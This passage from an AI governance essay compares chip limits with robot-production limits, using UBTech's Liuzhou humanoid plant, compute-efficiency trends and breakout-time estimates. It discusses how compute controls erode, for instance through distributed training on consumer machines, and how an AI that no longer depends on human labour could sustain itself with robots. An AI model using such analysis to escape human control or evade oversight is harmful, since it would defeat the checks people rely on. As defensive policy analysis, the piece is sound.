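Factories where robots build robots are harder to recognize than data centers. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) uses the phrase "robots making robots" for a UBTech plant in Liuzhou that began production in September 2026 and can make 10,000 humanoids a year. The plant covers 14,000 square meters, about two soccer fields, and needs no unusual power supply or cooling that a satellite would notice. Inspectors could compare hours worked with output. If 500 people worked 2,000 hours each to make 10,000 robots, that would be 100 hours per robot. A fall to ten hours could mean that machines had taken over the work, or only that suppliers were delivering larger preassembled parts.

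### Whether chips are the better target

Chips are a more practical target than robots for limits on dangerous AI. Their supply chain is narrow, large computing sites are easy to spot, and most of the economy could carry on without the restricted chips. Limits on computing would also slow the development of robot "brains". By contrast, a general limit on robots would require inspectors in thousands of factories that have nothing to do with AI.

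The main objection is that limits on chips become less effective over time, because better algorithms need less computing to reach the same ability and each new chip does more. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, too few for satellites to find reliably. In just over six years it would need only 100, which fit in the shipping container. New methods also let developers train models over slow connections between scattered computers, some of them ordinary consumer machines.

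Baker and colleagues accept that rules on computing power probably can't hold back a particular AI ability forever. They see these rules as a way to oversee the newest models while people prepare defenses. AI's physical dependence on humans could be one of those defenses. A person can copy an AI model in minutes, but building a robot still takes motors, gears and weeks of human work. Better software would reduce the number of robots an AI needed to sustain itself, but not to zero.

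Chip limits deserve priority because inspectors could enforce them now, at least at large sites. Limits on robots are worth adding where the two overlap, above all in chip plants. Robot limits would be a poor replacement for chip limits, but they might still work after chip limits had stopped working.

### How much warning countries would need

An agreement is tolerable if the other parties can respond before a cheater gains a decisive advantage. The time a cheater needs to gain that advantage, called the breakout time, should be longer than the time the others need to detect the cheating, agree on a response and carry it out.

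Suppose countries updated their robot registers every three months and needed another three months to inspect and decide. If they responded by making their own robots, building a new factory in the West would take about two years, for a total of about 30 months, while converting an idle car plant would take six months, for a total of 12.

At the 2025 rate of installation, China would need almost seven years to double its stock of industrial robots. If it doubled its installations every year, it would need almost three. Both are longer than the 30 months Western countries would need to find secret robots and respond. But if finding the robots took a year instead of three months, the Western total would rise to 39 months, which would be too slow in the second case. If robots built robots and the stock doubled every year, even countries with converted car plants would barely respond in time.

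The number of humanoids could grow much faster. UBTech's Liuzhou plant can make one every ten minutes, so it needs only about 1,700 working hours to make its 10,000 robots. If it had enough parts and ran day and night for a year, it could make over 50,000 in the same building. A cap on humanoids would therefore have to cover factory capacity or parts as well as finished robots.

The comparison is reversed for chips. A large data center is easy to find, but a government that kept one could exceed the draft treaty's training limit within hours. Inspectors would have no useful warning unless the chips were already out of the government's control or technically unable to run the forbidden training.

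If governments couldn't agree on a cap, they could still exchange registers and allow visits. An article in War on the Rocks calls a promise to give warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap" but says it could make surprises less damaging. It adds that each additional check may reveal strategically valuable secrets, a particular problem in factories that make both cars and weapons.

These estimates assume that countries want to preserve the balance of power. If countries instead want AI to stay physically dependent on people, building more robots in response to cheating would make matters worse, so they would have to stop the cheater with trade embargoes or threats, which might take six months to work. Adding six months for detection and decisions gives a minimum breakout time of about a year.

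General restraint could probably provide that much time. Replacing ten million workers would take about 3.3 million humanoids if each covered three shifts. Denain and Rivière think makers could be producing 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. At that rate, building 3.3 million would take between one and just over two years.

Narrow restraint would give far less warning. If 3,000 technicians were the only people AI still needed, a thousand capable humanoids could replace them, and the Liuzhou plant could make that many in a week of nonstop production. A staffing rule at chip plants would be the easiest limit to inspect, but to keep the breakout time anywhere near a year, countries would also have to limit the number of robots able to do those jobs.
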